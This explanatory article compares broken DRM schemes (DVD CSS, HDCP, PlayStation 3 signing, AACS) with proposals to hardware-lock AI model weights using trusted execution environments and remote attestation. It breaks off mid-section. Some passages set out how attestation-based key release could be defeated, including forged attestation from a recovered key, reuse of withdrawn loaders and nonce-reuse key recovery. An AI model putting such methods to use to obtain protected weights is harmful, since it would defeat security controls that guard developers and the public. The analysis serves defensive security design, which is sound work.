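# What broken DRM keys show about locking AI model weights to hardware

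## How media keys and model weights are tied to a device

Digital rights management (DRM) is a set of technical measures that let customers use digital content only in the ways its owner permits. Film studios, broadcasters and game publishers have used it for decades. They encrypt films, channels and games so that only approved players, set-top boxes and consoles can decrypt them. Attackers have broken most of the well-known schemes.

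Some engineers and policy researchers now want to protect artificial intelligence in a similar way. A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who has those numbers in readable form can run the model. It runs on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic involved, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Hardware-locked weights are weights that the developer stores only in encrypted form, with a decryption key that works only inside approved accelerators, so a thief who copied the file could not run the model. Film studios had much the same hope for their discs, and whether weights would fare better depends on how closely the parts of the two systems match.

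### From guarding a file to guarding a key

Anyone can copy a digital file perfectly and almost for free, so an owner who has to hand one over loses control of what happens to it. An encrypted file can still be copied, but the copies are useless without the key, so the owner only has to guard the key. For AI models, the key is far smaller than the file it protects. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, while a 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes.

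*CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposed file format for encrypted language models, relies on keeping the keys secret. Its threat model assumes that an attacker has the whole file and any tool for inspecting or reverse-engineering it, but not the keys. It also assumes that a trustworthy server distributes the keys, and it leaves the protection of that server and of key distribution out of scope. That scope is reasonable for a file format, but it excludes the stage where much of what went wrong with DRM happened, after somebody had put a key into a device that a stranger owned.

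### The key chain in a film player

Suppose a studio wants a film, M, to play on n approved players. The studio picks a random content key, K, which directly decrypts the film, and puts the encrypted film, E(K, M), on every disc. Each player i contains its own device key, Dᵢ, which its maker installed at the factory. The studio encrypts K under each device key and adds the results, E(D₁, K) through E(Dₙ, K), to the disc. Encrypting one key under another is called key wrapping. To play the film, player i finds its own entry, uses Dᵢ to recover K, uses K to recover M, and sends the picture to the screen. Commercial schemes follow this outline but use more intermediate keys and a more compact list.

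Wrapping lets the studio encrypt the film once and repeat only the film's key, wrapped separately for each player. A wrapped 128-bit key takes about 16 bytes, so a thousand entries add about 16 kilobytes to a disc that holds gigabytes. Wrapping also makes revocation possible, which means the studio can exclude a compromised player from later releases by leaving its entry off new discs. Discs already sold keep the entry, so the player can still decrypt them.

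The content key K and the film M have no subscript because they are the same for every player, whatever its device key. One extracted device key therefore opens every disc that carries an entry for it. A scheme can be weaker still if it relies on a global secret, whose loss exposes the whole system rather than one device. Every device may also share a flaw. In what security engineers call a class break, an attacker who finds the flaw in one player can use it on every player of that design, even if their device keys differ.

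An online service replaces the list on the disc with a server. The player asks for K, and the server confirms that the player is approved before sending K wrapped for that player alone. This version comes closest to the plans for AI weights. Ultra HD Blu-ray discs still use an encryption scheme called AACS, and playing them on a PC requires particular software and hardware. GNU Project's *Proprietary DRM*, a catalogue compiled by campaigners against DRM, criticizes this requirement. In every version, the film must exist unencrypted somewhere inside the customer's machine for anyone to watch it.

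### The same chain for weights

Model weights rely on two mechanisms in place of the approved player. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the machine's own operator. In remote attestation, a device sends a signed statement about its identity and software, which a server checks before releasing a key to the device.

In a design described by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the model's owner encrypts the weights with a data encryption key, which is another name for the content key, and encrypts that key with a second one that stays in a key server. The encrypted weights can then be kept in ordinary cloud storage. To run the model, the machine's operator starts a TEE containing a small loader program. The hardware computes hashes, called measurements, of the boot process, the operating system and the loader. This chain of measurements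 ordinarily begins in the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, which the manufacturer fixes at production and normally cannot patch. The hardware then signs a document containing the measurements and a new public key, whose matching private key stays in the TEE.

The loader sends this document to the key server with the wrapped key. The server verifies the signature, compares the measurements with those of the approved program, unwraps the data key and re-encrypts it under the fresh public key. The operator's software carries the reply back into the TEE but cannot read it. The loader then recovers the data key inside the TEE and decrypts the weights in memory that even the operating system cannot access.

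The weights still have to reach the accelerator, a separate chip. In the arrangement that most resembles the film player, the accelerator has its own TEE, attests for itself and decrypts the weights, while the host computer only passes along data it cannot read. In another, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so readable weights exist in two places.

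The one real improvement over the disc is that the accelerator stores no wrapped copy of the content key. The key arrives only after a check, and the model owner can log each release, refuse it, or keep the server offline except when a model has to load. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also say the loader must contain none of the owner's secrets, because anyone could take the program apart and find them. But the hardware does contain a secret, the private key behind its attestation signatures. An attacker who obtained that private key could forge a statement from an approved device and ask the server for the content key. The paper lists such a forgery among its risks.

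If the key server runs in the owner's cloud account, anyone with permission under the server's access policy can read the weights without knowing a key. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account can rewrite that policy and decrypt the weights without attacking any chip. For the models most worth stealing, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which requires the TEE itself to generate and keep the encryption key. An intruder then can't decrypt the weights by changing the access policy, and the weights' security depends entirely on the hardware.

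### What exists and what is still a proposal

Much of this chain is already commercially available. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a December 2024 working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reported that NVIDIA had built TEEs into its H100 data-center GPU and its upcoming Blackwell series. It also warned that the H100's protections could not stop an attacker with physical access to the chip. Software for attested key release exists too. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system in which the model provider sends its key to the TEE only after both sides have verified each other. Not all AI chips support confidential computing, though. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post from after November 2025, Jang noted that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip they run on, and that Google's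 TPUs did not yet support the technique.

For smaller devices outside data centers, *Tessera* (2026) describes a design in which the memory shared by the processor and the accelerator holds only encrypted weights. The key goes from a secure component straight into hardware registers, so anyone who freezes the memory chips or taps the connecting wires gets only ciphertext. Readable weights appear only in the accelerator's internal memory, which the hardware wipes before another task can use the accelerator.

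All of these let an owner choose to lock a model. A more ambitious proposal is for the chips themselves to enforce a rule that weights must be locked. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) describes accelerators that could require developers to encrypt weights so that only specified flexHEG devices can use them. Any technically viable way around the check, including sophisticated physical tampering, would have to permanently disable the chip. One suggested way to disable it is a charge of nanothermite. The memo rates the system's components between 2 and 6 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, sets a goal of 7 or above for all of them, and gives the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for compelling prototypes. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), which lists encryption of exported weights among the possible controls, expresses confidence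 that some variant is feasible and calls for further research.

Two later surveys suggest that the hard parts remain unsolved. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware and the prevention of model theft as open problems. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still described its "secure weight module" as a proposed device. The module would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary, with no general-purpose software, because existing TEEs "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries."

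### Who has compared this with DRM

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, calling confidential computing on the H100 "a form of digital rights management for AI models." It describes a range of ways to tie a model to hardware, from the H100 at the mild end, through models that run correctly only on one particular chip, to chips with the weights permanently built into the circuit.

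Chris Rohlf (2024) had made the connection two years earlier in a post on what he called "Hardware Enabled AI Governance", which he found conceptually very similar to DRM in its design, enforcement and implementation. But the proposals he discusses would control the use of a GPU rather than access to encrypted content such as a film. The GPU would check a signed license before it ran a large training job and would report its usage afterwards.

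Hardware-locked weights need stronger security than usage controls do. Rohlf asks that the cost of an attack rise at least in proportion to the number of chips the attacker wants to unlock. A software flaw common to all chips fails this test, since finding it once unlocks them all. A design that forces the attacker to extract a separate key from each chip with custom laboratory equipment might pass. The test works well for usage controls, because training a large model takes thousands of chips and an attacker who unlocks one gains only that one. It is far too lenient for hardware-locked weights, because an attacker who opens a single chip while it holds the weights gets the whole model.

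An older observation about secrets stored on devices that other people hold underlies both comparisons. Schneier and Shostack (1999), in *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*, examined who controls each part of a smart card system. Smart cards are credit-card-sized computers, then used for payment, building access and pay television. Often the person carrying the card must not learn what is stored in it. Schneier and Shostack pointed out that this person can take the card to a laboratory, run any experiments he likes, and destroy a few cards to learn how the rest work. Such attacks had already been particularly effective against pay-TV cards. When hackers claimed in 2021 to have obtained root keys for Sony's PlayStation 5, Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, wrote that the lessons of 1999 were general and still applied. He doubted that anyone can make a computer hack-proof, especially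 one "physically in the hands of the hackers." He was not writing about AI, and it is disputed whether anyone trying to extract model weights would have this kind of physical control over an AI accelerator.

### The argument from precedent

The case against hardware-locked weights often amounts to little more than "DRM always gets broken." Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The device holds the key or can derive it.
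2. An adversary controls at least one such device.
3. One extraction is enough, because plaintext copies freely.
4. The adversary has the time and the motive to carry the extraction through.

If all four are true, the content eventually escapes. The argument needs every one of them, and they are not equally secure for weights.

The premise about the key is the hardest to avoid. A player must decrypt a film to show it, and an accelerator needs readable weights to multiply by them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, would remove this need, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for AI models at the required scale and speed. "Derive" here includes obtaining a key from a server, so an accelerator that stores no content key but can get one by proving its identity satisfies the premise as long as the server keeps responding.

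The two cases can differ most in who controls the device. A studio has to sell players to the public, but a developer can run its model in its own building, so that it both holds the hardware and owns the secret. Schneier and Shostack recommended merging roles in this way because it removes a whole category of attack without making any chip stronger. An outsider would have to break in or recruit an employee. The developer loses this advantage if it installs the model on a customer's premises or with a local hosting company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name both arrangements as reasons to want confidential computing.

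*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes scrambling a model's weights with a key computed from a physical "fingerprint" of an authorized chip. One fingerprint, the pattern of ones and zeros that a chip's memory settles into at power-on, provides more than 256 bits of unpredictability, far too many to guess, although current firmware does not give access to it. Another, based on how many clock cycles a series of operations takes, provides fewer than 20 bits. At the guessing speed reported for a small image-recognition model, searching 20 bits takes about sixteen days. Clifford and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model file but no authorized hardware, so their results don't cover an adversary who owns an approved chip and can read the fingerprint from it or let it unscramble the weights.

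If one extraction is enough to release the content, the number of devices matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that each device an attacker holds has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the content while it still needs protection. With one device, the chance of a leak is 0.1 percent. With a thousand, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real devices are not independent, since a class break opens all of them or none, so the calculation only illustrates why the owner has to protect every device. After one extraction the lock no longer matters, because a decrypted film plays on any screen and readable weights run on any accelerator with enough memory, approved or not. One extraction would not be enough if what came out of one device were useless elsewhere, as it is with the usage controls that Rohlf describes.

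DRM's attackers had plenty of time and motive, yet some locks have lasted. Rohlf mentions the Secure Enclave, the security chip in Apple's iPhone, which has largely held up in recent years, and CNAS offers it as a model of good design. Rohlf replies that whoever wants to defeat controls on AI chips will spend far more than anyone spends on unlocking a phone. He may well be right, but the record of DRM cannot settle how much those attackers will spend. It also matters how long a lock lasts. Ten years is too short for a film that still sells after that, but perhaps long enough for a model that its owner retired after two.

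Because the premises can fail separately, the general record of broken DRM shows little about model weights, and each type of failure needs its own test. A failure carries over to weights if the same cause is present in the weights system and has the same effect there. Some DRM software shipped with device keys inside the program, where a patient attacker could extract them. A loader built to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's rule contains no such key, so the cause is missing. Output capture, which means copying content after an approved device has decrypted it, is as possible with an AI model as with a film, but the effect differs because recording a model's answers doesn't copy its weights, whereas recording the screen does copy the film. An approved program with a known flaw meets both conditions. If the key server still accepts an old version of the loader after its owner has withdrawn it,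 an attacker can start that version, exploit the flaw and receive the weights key. Similarly, the owner of a cracked player can keep opening every new disc that still carries an entry for that player.

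## Keys recovered by mathematics: DVD, HDCP and PlayStation 3

Attackers calculated some DRM secrets without opening a protected chip, using data that was public or easy to obtain, such as the contents of an ordinary disc or the signatures on a console's software. Better tamper resistance would not have helped, because the calculation did not involve the hardware. Similar data exists for a locked model, including the encrypted file and the signed statements that accelerators send to a key server. Whether anyone could calculate a key from this data depends on the mathematics of the scheme, which had a different fault in each of the three best-known DRM cases.

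### The DVD's 40-bit keys

The film and electronics industries introduced the Content Scramble System (CSS) around 1996 to encrypt films on DVD, and disclosed its design only to licensees. In *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, Stevenson (1999) described how CSS works using anonymously posted source code, without having read any official documentation.

Each DVD player holds a small set of player keys, which are its device keys. Each disc carries 409 copies of its disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. A player decrypts the copy meant for it, uses the disc key to decrypt a title key, and uses the title key, which is the content key, to decrypt the film.

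All these keys are 40 bits long, so each has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. Hoy (2000), the president of the association that licensed CSS, told a California court that the export laws of many industrialized countries, including the United States, had prohibited longer keys. Stevenson thought governments had set the limit at 40 bits so that such ciphers would be easy to break.

An attacker trying a trillion keys must be able to recognize the right one, and every DVD provides a way to do so. The disc stores its disc key encrypted under itself, next to the 409 wrapped copies. A player may have to try several of its own keys, and it checks each resulting disc key by using it to decrypt this value. If the result equals that disc key, the key is correct. The test doesn't involve a player key, so anyone with a disc and a computer could run it on one possible disc key after another.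 Stevenson learned by email that people had already done this. The check value would have been harmless with a 128-bit key and a sound cipher, since nobody can try 2¹²⁸ keys.

### DeCSS and the key from Xing's player

On 6 October 1999, a Windows program called DeCSS appeared online that copied films from DVDs to a hard disk in unencrypted form. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, had written its user interface. According to the Norwegian appeals court that acquitted him in 2003, a collaborator known as "the nomad" had obtained the decryption code by taking apart Xing's software DVD player, whose keys were more or less openly accessible.

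Hoy tested which keys DeCSS contained. When he blanked out Xing's entry among the keys that the drive had read from a disc, the copy DeCSS made would not play. When he blanked out every entry except Xing's, the film played. He concluded that DeCSS relied on Xing's key alone. The test is sensible, although his association had an obvious interest in the result because it was suing people who had republished DeCSS and wanted to show that the break had begun with a violation of Xing's license, which prohibited reverse engineering.

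Someone had taken a device key from Xing's badly protected program, but the studios could still revoke that key by leaving Xing's entry off new discs. Revocation lost its value after 25 October, when an anonymous poster sent source code for CSS to the mailing list of LiViD, a project to make DVDs play on Linux, and outsiders could study the cipher itself. Stevenson posted his first attack two days later and his third on 30 October.

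### Why secure key storage made no difference

The CSS cipher expands a 40-bit key into a stream of seemingly random bytes, which it combines with the data on the disc. It produces the stream by adding the outputs of two shift registers, simple circuits that generate a long sequence of bits from a short starting value. Two bytes of the key set the first register's starting value, and the other three set the second's.

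An attacker who knows six bytes of the stream can guess the starting value of the first register, which has only 2¹⁶ (65,536) possibilities. For each guess, he subtracts that register's output from the known stream. If the guess is right, the remainder is the second register's output. He uses three bytes of the remainder to work out the second register's state and the next three to check the guess. He searches only 16 bits instead of 40 because the design lets him recover the two parts of the key separately.

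CSS adds a scrambling step when it wraps keys, but Stevenson could undo it with 256 guesses. Anyone with one player key could then find the others. Someone with Xing's key, for example, can decrypt a disc key, which the disc also stores encrypted under hundreds of other player keys. They then know both the input and the output of each encryption, and the cipher is weak enough that they can work out the player key used. According to Hoy's declaration, Stevenson announced on 28 October that a competent programmer could derive all 400 or so player keys from a single one in five to ten minutes on an ordinary PC.

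The third attack needed no player key. It worked backwards from the check value to the disc key in about 2²⁵ (33.5 million) steps, roughly 33,000 times fewer than trying every key. This took less than 18 seconds on a 450 MHz Pentium III. Sometimes the search produced several candidate keys, and the attacker had to try each one on the film.

In *DVD Encryption Broken*, Schneier (1999) argued that software players could never hide their keys from somebody with debugging tools. He allowed that the DVD scheme would work if decryption and display both took place inside tamperproof hardware, though he considered such hardware largely a myth. He would have been right if the cipher had been strong, but Stevenson pointed out that even perfect hardware could not have protected films encrypted with CSS, because an attacker could find a disc's key from the disc alone. Leaving Xing's entry off new discs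 would not have helped either, because they would still have carried the check value.

A similar failure had already happened in pay television. *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes Videocrypt, which scrambled each line of the picture by cutting it at a secret point and swapping the two pieces. Neighboring lines look much alike, so a computer can find the cuts by matching the lines up, however well the subscriber's smart card manages its keys. Markus Kuhn did this in 1995, when keeping pace with a live broadcast took a university supercomputer. By 2000, a PC was fast enough.

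### HDCP and the matrix behind every device key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen so that nobody can record the decrypted film from the cable. Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes* (2006) explains that when the two devices connect, they must verify that each other is an authorized HDCP device and compute a secret key together. They have to do this without a server, even if they come from different manufacturers.

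A central authority gives each device a public vector, which is a list of twenty ones and twenty zeros, and a private vector, which is a list of forty 56-bit numbers. The devices exchange their public vectors. Each then adds up the numbers in its own private vector at the positions where the other's public vector has a one, and keeps only the last 56 bits of the sum. The authority has chosen the vectors so that both devices get the same result, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper who sees only the public vectors can't compute it.

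To make the totals agree, the authority uses a secret 40-by-40 matrix, S. It multiplies each device's public vector, v, by S to get the device's private vector, u = S·v. The HDCP specification did not describe how the authority generated its keys, but Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues worked it out in 2001 in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*. They proved that any method that produces working keys must be equivalent to multiplying by such a matrix.

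The fault is the linear relation between public and private vectors. When the public vectors of two devices add up to that of a third, their private vectors also add up to the third's. An attacker with enough private vectors can therefore combine them into the keys of devices he has never seen.

A small version with two numbers in each vector shows the problem. All calculations are modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. Suppose the authority's secret matrix has the rows (3, 5) and (5, 2).

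- Device A has the public vector (1, 0), so its private vector is (3, 5).
- Device B has the public vector (1, 1), so its private vector is (3 + 5, 5 + 2) = (8, 7).

When they connect, A computes 3×1 + 5×1 = 8 and B computes 8×1 + 7×0 = 8, so they share the key 8. Suppose an attacker extracts both private vectors. Subtracting A's public vector from B's gives (0, 1), and subtracting A's private vector from B's gives (5, 2), which is the private vector of device (0, 1), a device the attacker never held. If the attacker connects to B as that device, he computes 5×1 + 2×1 = 7, B computes 8×0 + 7×1 = 7, and B accepts him as a licensed device. He also has both rows of the matrix, (3, 5) and (5, 2), so he can issue keys just as the authority does. For a new device (1, 2), the private vector is (3 + 10, 5 + 4) = (13, 9), or (2, 9) modulo 11.

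Real HDCP vectors have 40 numbers, so the attacker needs 40 devices instead of two, and their public vectors must be sufficiently different from one another. Crosby and colleagues tested this with randomly generated vectors. A set of 40 was enough 29.5 percent of the time, a set of 44 was enough 94 percent of the time, and a set of 50 was almost always enough. Since devices reveal their public vectors to anyone who connects, an attacker could check that he had a suitable set before opening any of them. Once he had the private vectors, an ordinary desktop computer could recover the master secret in seconds.

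He could get the private vectors by breaking open 40 devices, reverse-engineering 40 video programs, or buying them. The license agreement offered manufacturers 10,000 key pairs for $16,000 ($1.60 each), which was far more pairs than the calculation required.

With the matrix, the attacker can listen in on any two devices and impersonate either. Revocation can't stop him because he can generate new keys that are on no revocation list. Crosby and colleagues considered whether the authority could repair the scheme by signing each public vector. That would stop an attacker from making up keys for new devices, but he could still compute the private vectors of genuine devices and read their traffic.

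The designers told Crosby and colleagues that they chose such a fragile scheme because HDCP had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a chip. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a secure system with conventional cryptography would need just under 30,000. The weakness was already known from a very similar scheme that Rolf Blom had published in the 1980s. He had recognized at once that users could pool their keys to break it.

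### The master key appears in 2010

Crosby and colleagues recommended abandoning HDCP. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson reached a similar verdict that year and told IT World Canada (2001) that an experienced person could recover the master key in about two weeks. He did not publish his method because he feared being prosecuted or sued under American copyright law. Five years later, Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* observed that none of this seemed to have changed Hollywood's plans.

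In September 2010 somebody anonymously posted the 40-by-40 matrix online, with instructions for generating device keys from it. Intel tested it and confirmed within days that it was genuine. Intel's spokesman Tom Waldrop said the company was still investigating how someone might have obtained or determined it. Silicon UK reported this under the headline *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*, although Waldrop's answer left open whether the matrix had been stolen. Intel later said it believed somebody had reverse-engineered the key, and threatened to sue anyone who made unlicensed devices with it.

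The threat made sense because software alone was not thought to be enough to exploit the key. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quoted an assessment that HDCP, unlike CSS, required custom hardware, so the danger to Hollywood came from makers of black-market devices rather than another program like DeCSS. The need for hardware limited the immediate damage, but the key was no longer secret.

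There is some evidence about who recovered the key, most of it from the people who may have done it. In December 2010 the hacker group fail0verflow gave a talk about the PlayStation 3. *Console Hacking 2010*, the slides for that talk (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), mentions an earlier project that had been in the news that year, "the full reconstruction of" something whose name is blacked out. Another slide presents a list of numbers as decryption keys from the console, but they are 56 bits long, too short for the console's cipher, and the first two match entries in the HDCP matrix. The matrix had been public for three months, so people who had no part in recovering the key could have included the numbers as a joke.

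But one of the speakers, segher, returned to the subject fourteen years later in *The Master Key* (segher and Wanda, 2024), a talk given with a colleague. Its announcement on the website of CCC, the German hacker association, is in the first person and describes waiting to see what Intel and the rest of the world would do. It reads as if the writer took part in the release. If so, the group probably calculated the key, as Intel suspected, and did not get it from an insider. We know the mathematics works in practice because in January 2011 Rob Johnson and two colleagues at Stony Brook University reported recovering the master key from the private keys of 41 monitors.

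### The PlayStation 3's repeated number

Sony's PlayStation 3 was designed to run only programs that carry Sony's digital signature. Sony creates the signature with a private key, and the console checks it with a matching public key. No console contains the private key, so an attacker could not find it by taking consoles apart. In a talk on 29 December 2010, fail0verflow showed how to calculate the private key from Sony's signatures.

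Sony used a standard signature method called ECDSA. In the notation of bushing and colleagues, k is the private key, e is a hash of the program (a short number computed from its contents), and m is a number that the signer is supposed to choose at random for each signature. N is a large public number, and all arithmetic on the signature is modulo N. The signature consists of two numbers, R and S:

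R = the x-coordinate of mG

S = (e + kR) / m

Here G is a public point on an elliptic curve, and mG is the result of adding G to itself m times by the curve's rules. Anyone who knows m can compute R, but nobody knows a practical way to compute m from R.

Someone who sees one signature knows e, R and S but not k or m. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, which he can't solve. A second signature adds an equation, but it should also add a fresh m, so he is no better off. If the signer uses the same m twice, however, R is also the same, and there are two equations with only two unknowns:

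S₁ = (e₁ + kR) / m

S₂ = (e₂ + kR) / m

Subtracting the second from the first removes k:

S₁ − S₂ = (e₁ − e₂) / m, so m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

With m known, either equation gives the private key:

k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R

For example, working modulo 11 again, suppose R is 4 (chosen here, not computed from a curve), the two hashes are 9 and 6, and the corresponding values of S are 5 and 4. Then m = (9 − 6) / (5 − 4) = 3, and k = (3×5 − 9) / 4 = 6 / 4. Dividing 6 by 4 modulo 11 means finding the number that gives 6 modulo 11 when multiplied by 4. That number is 7, since 4×7 = 28 = 22 + 6, so the private key is 7.

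Sony had repeated m in this way. According to a comment in a newsgroup discussion that Grieu (2011) started, each of Sony's signing keys seemed to have its own fixed m. An attacker doesn't need to search for the mistake, because two signatures with the same R reveal it. For comparison, bushing and colleagues showed their own signing program, which reads 30 fresh bytes from the computer's random number source for each signature. ECDSA itself was sound, and a few correct lines of code would have protected the key.

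Four days after the talk, the hacker known as GeoHot published the console's root key. Anyone could use it to sign a program as if it came from Sony, as SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) explained. According to the slides of bushing and colleagues, Sony could neither update nor revoke the first two loaders on existing consoles, the small programs that start everything else.

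Sony also encrypted its software, which the signing key could not decrypt. The decryption keys came from a separate programming error that fail0verflow exploited. One of the loaders copied a list of revoked programs into protected memory and took the length of the copy from the list, so an attacker could supply an overlong list and overwrite the loader's code. The decryption keys let an attacker read Sony's programs, but the console would accept an altered copy only if it was signed with the signing key.

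### The same faults in a system for weights

The weak encryption in CSS is the easiest fault to avoid. Its successor, AACS, already used the standard cipher AES with 128-bit keys, and a designer of hardware-locked weights has no reason to use anything weaker. A machine fast enough to try every CSS key in one second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

A strong cipher does not help if the key comes from a secret that is easy to guess. The timing-based chip fingerprint that Clifford and colleagues examined would be easy to guess, because even the short keys of CSS had over a million times as many possible values as the fingerprint does.

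HDCP's fault disappears if each accelerator has its own key, generated independently at random. Someone who extracts the private keys of 40 chips, or 40,000, then learns nothing about any other chip's key. Remote attestation also removes the need for a scheme like HDCP's, because a server can verify a chip's signature without sharing a secret with it. A budget of 10,000 gates is no constraint on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. A manufacturer might still derive all its chip keys from one master secret, because that is easier to administer. If it used a standard one-way function, nobody could work out the master secret from the chip keys, but anyone who stole the secret from the manufacturer could compute every chip's key.

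HDCP itself shows that standard ciphers aren't enough. Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) examined version 2 of the protocol, a complete redesign that used AES and the standard public-key method RSA. To save time on later connections, the screen encrypted the shared key and had the player store the result. The screen encrypted the key by combining it with a stream of pseudo-random bits, and combining the result with the same bits again would decrypt it. The player could make the screen use the same bits twice. An attacker posing as a player could therefore send back the encrypted key as if it were a new one, and the screen would "encrypt" it back into the original. Version 2.2 fixed this flaw by having the screen contribute a random value of its own.

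The PlayStation 3 had a closely related problem. It reused a number, m, that should have been new for each signature. This fault is the most likely to recur with weights, because it can occur in any product that makes ECDSA signatures, however good the design. It recurred after 2010 in firewalls from Cisco, a major manufacturer of security products. *Randomness of random in Cisco ASA*, a 2023 presentation by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the company CryptoExperts, analyzed more than 313,000 ECDSA certificates from Cisco's ASA firewalls. About 26 percent contained a repeated m.

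With the firewalls, one lost key can also lead to others. An attacker who has calculated a device's private key can use m = (e + kR) / S to work out every m that the device has used. If another device has used one of those numbers, a single signature from it reveals its private key too. The presentation describes repeating these two steps to recover more keys. Independent device keys don't prevent this if the devices all use the same faulty random number generator.

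Attestation requires accelerators to produce signatures constantly, and in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic these pass through the machine's operator. An operator could look for a repeated m by starting the program as often as he liked and collecting the signatures, without touching the chip. If he found one and calculated the attestation key, he could forge the statement that makes the server release the weights key. On the PlayStation 3, fail0verflow needed one key to sign programs and others to decrypt them, but in a system that releases decryption keys in response to a valid signature, the signing key is enough to obtain them.

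The extent of the damage would depend on which key an attacker recovered. With the attestation key of a single accelerator, the attacker could impersonate only that accelerator, and the server could stop accepting it once the owner found out. With the manufacturer's signing key, which certifies that an attestation key belongs to a genuine chip, the attacker could create credentials for any number of fake accelerators. The key that signs the chip's firmware is the closest counterpart to Sony's. It would let the attacker run a forged update on a genuine accelerator, but the server should refuse that accelerator because the update's measurements would not match those of the approved version, unless the forged code started early enough to falsify them.

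Manufacturers can easily guard against the repeated number. They can compute m from the private key and the message with a hash function, so that different messages get different numbers even if the random number generator fails. They can also collect signatures from their products before shipping them and look for repeated values of R. That test would have exposed Sony's mistake. It would miss a generator whose numbers are biased but don't repeat, and a bias can also reveal the private key if there are enough signatures.

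## Keys taken from the weakest approved device: AACS and streaming video

A system with a strong cipher and properly random keys can still fail if one approved device handles a key where the device's owner can read it. All approved devices have to open the same content, so an attacker can pick the least protected one. Xing's DVD player was such a device, although the CSS cipher was so weak that attackers soon didn't need the player. AACS, which replaced CSS, had a sound cipher, but hobbyists still extracted keys within a year of the first discs.

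Suppose, with invented figures, that a film plays on four kinds of player. Three of them each have a 1 percent chance of leaking a key in a given year, and the fourth has a 20 percent chance. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99³ × 0.8, or about 22 percent. Eliminating the risk from the first three would reduce this only to 20 percent, while cutting the fourth's risk to 1 percent would reduce it to about 4 percent.

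### What each AACS key opens

AACS protects films on Blu-ray and its defunct rival, HD DVD. Three other keys come between the device keys in a player and the title key that decrypts the film. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, listed them all in a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's 2007 congress.

| Key | How the player gets it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Device keys | The manufacturer installs them | Every disc that the player can play |
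| Processing key | The player computes it from its device keys | The media key on every disc that uses this processing key |
| Media key | The player decrypts it from a header on the disc | With a disc's volume ID, that disc's volume unique key |
| Volume unique key | The player computes it from the media key and the volume ID | The title keys on that disc |
| Title key | The player decrypts it from the disc | One film |

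The header, called the media key block, contains the media key encrypted under one or more processing keys. The volume ID is a number on the disc that a PC's drive gives only to approved player software. An attacker with a processing key therefore still needs the volume ID to decrypt the film, but one with the title key can decrypt it immediately.

### From title keys to device keys

In December 2006, hobbyists began extracting title keys from PC programs that played HD DVDs. Title keys for Blu-ray films followed in January. Princeton CITP called these attacks cumbersome because someone skilled had to obtain each disc and publish its key before anyone else could use it. Several websites collected the keys, but lawyers could threaten the people who ran them.

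In February 2007, arnezami, a member of the Doom9 video forum, extracted a processing key from an HD DVD player program. Arnezami said it could decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then in existence, and Princeton CITP agreed that this was apparently true. Someone could now write a copying program that treated all those discs as if unencrypted, without waiting for others to publish title keys.

Nobody had yet extracted a device key, but before the end of the month another forum member reported finding one in the program WinDVD 8. In early March, somebody published the private key that a competing program, PowerDVD, used to identify itself to the drive and obtain the volume ID. The AACS licensing authority announced in April that it had revoked the device keys of both programs. In late May, a day after the first discs with a new media key block went on sale, an anonymous poster published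 a processing key for those discs too.

All these keys came from software players on ordinary PCs, which fits Schneier's 1999 warning about DVD software. Even if a program refuses to run under a debugger, its owner can run it in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, then pause that machine and search its memory.

The designers of AACS had expected software players to be weaker. The EFF's talk described two sets of security rules. One required hardware players to resist tampering, and the other, mostly for software players, relied on regularly replacing keys and programs. Hardware players also used additional data on the disc that PC drives did not read, so keys extracted from a living-room player would not work in a program on an ordinary PC. This didn't help when keys leaked from a software player, because WinDVD's key decrypted the same films that hardware players played.

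### Why one processing key opened every disc

When the authority prepares a media key block, it divides the approved players into groups. Each possible group has its own processing key. Device keys are arranged in a tree so that a player can compute only the processing keys of groups it belongs to. The authority encrypts the media key once for each group, using that group's processing key, and the disc carries the encrypted copies. To exclude a player, the authority leaves it out of every group, so it can't recover the media key.

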